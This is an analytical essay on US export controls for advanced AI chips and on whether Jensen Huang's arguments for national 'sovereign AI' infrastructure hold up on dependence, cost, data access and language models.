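The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules for five other countries on November 19, 2026. According to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. NVIDIA counts some customers in Singapore and Malaysia as sovereign.

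Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company don't need this license if the exporter files reports, so Microsoft can receive chips in Kuala Lumpur more easily than a Malaysian cloud company can. The UAE's list has a similar effect because its American companies are listed without an expiry date. Sovereign AI was supposed to reduce reliance on foreign hyperscalers, but American policy now gives them an advantage in these countries.

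The other main change affects data centers everywhere, including those in France, Germany and Canada. Chinese companies could previously rent computing abroad on chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS now requires a license for chips going to a data center that supplies "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Since 2024, the Commerce Department has been investigating possible chip diversion involving Singapore-based Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

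BIS measures the permitted amount in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. EconoTimes gives the limit as 12 million for one data center or a group of linked ones, unless BIS approves more. That is about 330 of NVIDIA's B200 Blackwell chips, based on their published speed, or 3% of the number in Munich. For example, Deutsche Telekom would probably need American approval to rent a thousand B200s to Kuka, a German robot maker owned by the Chinese appliance company Midea, even though the machines, the operator and the customer's factory are all in Germany.

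Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain licenses. Operators must also find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are exempt. Governments have reason to help with enforcement because BIS says it may impose import restrictions or new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

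The November rule makes the legal position of ordinary French, German and Canadian purchases slightly firmer. A worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips had remained in the regulations, but BIS had chosen to enforce it only for certain destinations and buyers. The new rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration framework that would have controlled exports to most of the world but was never enforced. The three countries now depend less on BIS choosing not to enforce the requirement, but BIS can add countries to the list of five.

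NVIDIA has set up a board committee on national security and export controls in response, 东方财富网 reports. The rules for its customers may change again. On November 20, the day after the rule took effect, President Trump told reporters, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", and promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them. He gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his officials.

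## Is it a sales pitch, and does the argument survive if it is?

Huang's case for sovereign AI is a sales pitch in that NVIDIA earns money when governments act on it. Critics also argue that buying NVIDIA's chips ties a country more closely to the United States, and that many governments will waste what they spend. These two charges matter more. Part of Huang's argument survives, but it is narrower than the case he made in Dubai and would justify buying far fewer chips.

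### The seller's motive

Jang, who traced the phrase "sovereign AI" to WalesOnline, also studied how it spread, using all 485 articles containing the phrase in the Nexis Uni news database as of April 19, 2025. Jang concluded that NVIDIA played a central role in shaping and spreading the term. The coverage celebrated national sovereignty but largely left out export licenses and the projects' dependence on American technology.

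The published version is a two-page summary that doesn't give the number of articles mentioning NVIDIA or licensing, so "central" is Jang's judgment, which readers can't check. The search also ended a few weeks before the Gulf deals of May 2025, which probably drew more attention to export licenses.

At London Tech Week in June 2025, Huang called Britain's AI researchers the envy of the world, then complained that Britain was the only AI ecosystem of its size without its own infrastructure. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, thought this "somewhat self-serving", since most of the chips in that infrastructure would be NVIDIA's. Not long afterwards, the British government promised £1 billion for AI computing by 2030 and £750 million for a supercomputer.

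A motive like this is a good reason to check Huang's claims, but it doesn't make them false. His complaint that Britain lacked its own infrastructure was right only if "its own" meant British-owned. According to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, the country hosts significant computing capacity, but overseas companies own or control much of it.

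Governments also have their own reasons for wanting sovereign AI. The Economist's *Nvidia’s lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*, from July 2025, mentions the European Commission's wish to catch up with America, India's worry about models trained mostly on English, and health officials' reluctance to put patients' records into foreign systems. A House of Commons committee has since warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies". Blair and Hague called for sovereign systems months before Huang did.

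NVIDIA's investments make independent advice harder to find, though. *I am giving you money!* (Basu, 2026) describes Huang shouting that line on stage in London as he announced stakes in five British startups. A minister deciding whether the country needs more computing would naturally ask local AI companies, but their advice is a little less reliable if NVIDIA owns part of them.

### Does buying the chips deepen dependence?

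Laurent objected that Europe's new data centers would run on hardware from an American company with 80% of the market, and that the chips would need updating or replacing every few years. Benaich (2025), an investor in AI startups, went further in *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*: "The harder nations push for AI independence, the deeper their dependencies become." He called the result "digital colonialism" and gave as one example Stargate UAE, which relies entirely on American chips and software.

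*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three aspects of a country's control over AI computing: how much of it is on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The paper surveyed nine large public cloud providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these had 132 data center clusters with AI chips in 33 countries, including 27 clusters in the EU.

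Europe does fairly well on territory but badly on ownership, and it has no chip supplier of its own. European companies ran only six of the 132, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, so foreign companies must have run at least 21 of the EU's 27. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* gives American designers over 95% of the chip total, and only the United States and China had any domestic supplier.

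The survey leaves out small local clouds, the kind of customer NVIDIA has been courting. A sale to Deutsche Telekom gives Germany more computing on its own soil and under German ownership, but the chips are still American, so Laurent and Benaich are right about the chips. Whether local computing and German ownership are worth having depends on what happens when the supply of chips stops.

Suppose two health ministries each offer doctors an AI assistant. One rents a US company's model over the internet. The other runs a downloaded open-weight model on NVIDIA chips it owns, in its own building and with its own staff. Now suppose the US government or the vendor cuts both ministries off.

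| | Rented American model | Open-weight model on owned NVIDIA chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | The model, and the assistant with it | New chips, vendor support and software updates |
| Degrades over years | Little, since the service has already gone | The number of working chips, software security, and speed compared with newer systems |
| Continues | The ministry's own records and any software that can use another model | The model, the assistant and access to the records |
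| Who can demand the data | US authorities, through the company | Mainly the country's own courts |

The first ministry's problem has a real precedent. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic disabled both for everyone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). It had released them three days earlier. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reports that officials had apparently found ways around the models' safeguards. No customer had done anything wrong, but a ministry that had switched to the new models that week would still have lost them. The order named only those two models, so the ministry could presumably have gone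 back to an older one.

A month later, the Trump administration began to decide which companies could use the newest American models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

The second ministry would notice very little on the first day. Its model is stored on its own disks, and its installed copy of CUDA runs without NVIDIA's permission, although any subscription software could lapse. The damage comes later. If 5% of the chips fail each year and the ministry can't replace them, 1,000 chips become about 770 after five years, which is enough to keep an assistant running, perhaps with longer waits. New open models may also need newer versions of CUDA, and old software accumulates security holes.

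CUDA would make it difficult to change supplier in the meantime, though moving a finished model is usually easier than moving the software that trained it. NVIDIA's rivals AMD and Intel are American too, so an embargo would probably cover their chips as well. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but the US government may object. Malaysia announced in May 2025 that Huawei's chips would power its national AI system, then quickly retracted the plan under American pressure, as Dale recounts.

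Owning the machines also greatly affects who can read the data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, lets American law enforcement make American companies hand over data stored anywhere in the world. Microsoft's French subsidiary confirmed under oath in June 2025 that it couldn't guarantee protection from US authorities even for data stored in France, according to ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute*. A company that has only sold a machine normally holds none of the data on it.

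Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025) worry in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* that NVIDIA could still collect valuable language data when governments use its cloud services and hosted models. They offer no evidence that it does so, and a ministry running its own copy of a model can avoid the risk by not using those services. Running its own copy gives a ministry much less protection where an American company operates the site, as OpenAI and Oracle are to do at Stargate UAE.

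Some arrangements fall in between. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, and both Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. The big cloud companies also sell systems that run disconnected from their networks. In a cutoff, such a system should behave much like the second ministry's, though Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how disconnected some of them really are.

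Benaich's paradox is therefore too strong. The second ministry may rely on NVIDIA more than the first does, since Google and Amazon also run models on their own chips. But it relies less on the United States, because it needs American cooperation only every few years, while the first ministry needs it every day. Laurent compared the danger to Europe's dependence on Russian gas. That comparison fits a rented model, which stops working when access is cut off, better than it fits owned chips, which keep working until they wear out.

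Laurent also reported a conference panel's reply that AI sovereignty is like a national airline, where who flies the planes matters far more than who built them. He answered that airlines can be relaxed about who builds their planes because they can buy from Airbus as well as Boeing. AI chips have no comparable supplier outside the United States and China, so his answer is a good argument for Benaich's proposal to invest in "good enough" alternatives, but a weaker one for renting everything until those alternatives exist.

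All of this assumes the chips have arrived. On October 22, 2026, the day after Huang's Berlin speech, Patience asked him whether NVIDIA would help with Europe's energy problems. By Patience's account, Huang said that if a site is delayed, the compute simply gets shipped elsewhere, because NVIDIA is the one standard architecture. Patience called this "an interesting position from a sovereignty point of view, to say the least".

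Chips lose value in a warehouse, so a government may keep its place in the delivery schedule only as long as its building work is on time. *黄仁勋怒批欧洲* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes such a delay at Loughton, near London, where Nscale had planned to open a data center in 2027. The British government had called it the country's largest for sovereign AI. The site can't get a grid connection until after 2030, and in October Microsoft, its intended main customer, pulled out.

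### Is it "not that costly"?

Huang's claim about cost is true of a modest system. Mistral's loan suggests a price of roughly $60,000 per chip, so 1,000 chips would cost about $60 million, or $12 million a year if they last five years. At two kilowatts per chip and an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add $3.5 million a year. Staff and buildings would cost extra, but many governments could afford the total. In Europe, power may be harder to get than to pay for, because Huxiu puts the wait for a grid connection at seven to ten years.

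Far more depends on whether the country adapts an existing model or tries to build one of the world's best. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a team takes an open model with 70 billion parameters and trains it further on 50 billion tokens of local text:

6 × 70 billion × 50 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

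One NVIDIA B200 chip, running at 40% of its top speed, would need about 6,500 hours. A hundred of them would finish in under three days. If the team instead trained a trillion-parameter model from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, it would need nearly 6,000 times as much computing. That would occupy 18,000 chips, the whole first phase of Mistral's plan, for almost three months. The team would also need a large staff and would go through many failed experiments before the final run.

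Public budgets show a similar gap. Dale reports that OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 organizations, has €37.4 million to develop open models for all the EU's official languages and several others by 2028. Singapore is leading a project of about $53 million for Southeast Asian languages. France plans a one-gigawatt campus costing €30 billion to €50 billion, roughly a thousand times the OpenEuroLLM budget. A country that wants to stay near the frontier also has to keep raising its budget as the leading models grow.

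Huang cited the speed of progress as a reason not to worry about cost, but it also makes hardware age quickly. A millionfold gain in ten years is about fourfold a year. At that pace, a new system would be about 60 times as fast as a three-year-old one. The real gap should be smaller, since some of the gain comes from better software that also runs on old machines. The old system can also still do as much work as when it was new, which is enough to run a hospital assistant but not to compete with OpenAI.

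The Economist warned that many sovereign AI projects risk "wasting vast sums of money". It quoted Kevin Xu, a hedge fund investor, who thought they might turn out "more like a palace than a factory". The difference lies mostly in how busy the machines are. A $60,000 chip that works around the clock for five years costs about $1.40 per hour of use. If it is idle four-fifths of the time, it costs about $7. A cloud company with thousands of customers can keep its chips busy more easily than a ministry can.

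The Economist's preferred alternative was to build national models on the "sovereign" services of American cloud companies, whose size also gives them bargaining power over NVIDIA. This would often be cheaper. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that countries behind the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from pursuing sovereignty. But a government that follows this advice accepts more of the risk the first ministry took, so the saving is clearest for work that can stop for a month without harm.

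### Do national-language models work?

Neither Huang in Dubai nor these critics cited a test of how much better a national model answers in its own language. The measured success in Dale's survey is Falcon-40B, a model from a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi. In mid-2023 it took first place from Meta's LLaMA on a public ranking of open models, but the ranking used English tests. The institute didn't release an Arabic model in the series until 2025. Falcon-40B shows that a lab outside the United States and China could build a competitive model, but not that Arabic speakers got better answers from it.

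A useful test would compare the adapted model with the open model it was built from and the best foreign model available, using the same questions written by native speakers. If the adapted model beats the open model but not the foreign one, the project has improved an open model without giving users a reason to prefer it. It could still be worth having as a fallback, or for records that can't leave the country. Until more governments publish such comparisons, the cultural part of Huang's argument is plausible but poorly tested.

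### What is left of Huang's argument?

Defenders of sovereign AI are most convincing when they argue that it widens access to computing. Nadia Carlsten, who runs the company behind Denmark's national AI supercomputer, Gefion, told The Economist that smaller companies and research institutes are "always at the back of the line" for computing. Researchers use Gefion for drug discovery and weather forecasting. Carlsten has an interest in promoting Gefion, but Meinhardt and colleagues also found that sovereign AI projects were giving some local developers their first real access to GPUs. None of the nine cloud providers in the Oxford survey had AI computing in South America outside Brazil or in Africa outside South Africa. A researcher in Lima can rent chips in Virginia, but a Peruvian hospital can't use them to process records that must stay in the country.

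Local machines also give a government some bargaining power. If it can run an adequate open model itself, it can refuse a price rise from an American model company or cloud. It doesn't have this power over NVIDIA, because it will want NVIDIA's next generation of chips. Supporting languages that large firms neglect is another good reason to spend public money, because a company gains little from serving a few hundred thousand speakers well. OpenEuroLLM plans to cover the languages of countries that are still negotiating to join the EU, such as Albania.

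Huang's premise about control holds up best. Machines a country owns keep running through a cutoff and put the data mostly under local law, provided a local organization operates them. His claim that AI infrastructure is affordable holds for adapting a model and running a modest service, but fails for any country that wants to keep up with the leaders. His claim that national data is a resource holds mainly where others can't copy the data. The claim that owning production keeps the value at home is the weakest, since a large part of the budget goes to NVIDIA and the rest pays off only if people use the resulting systems.

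These premises support having a model that no foreign company can withdraw and enough local computing to run essential services, but they don't show that every country needs an AI factory. A small state might meet those needs with a few hundred chips or a share in a neighbor's system.
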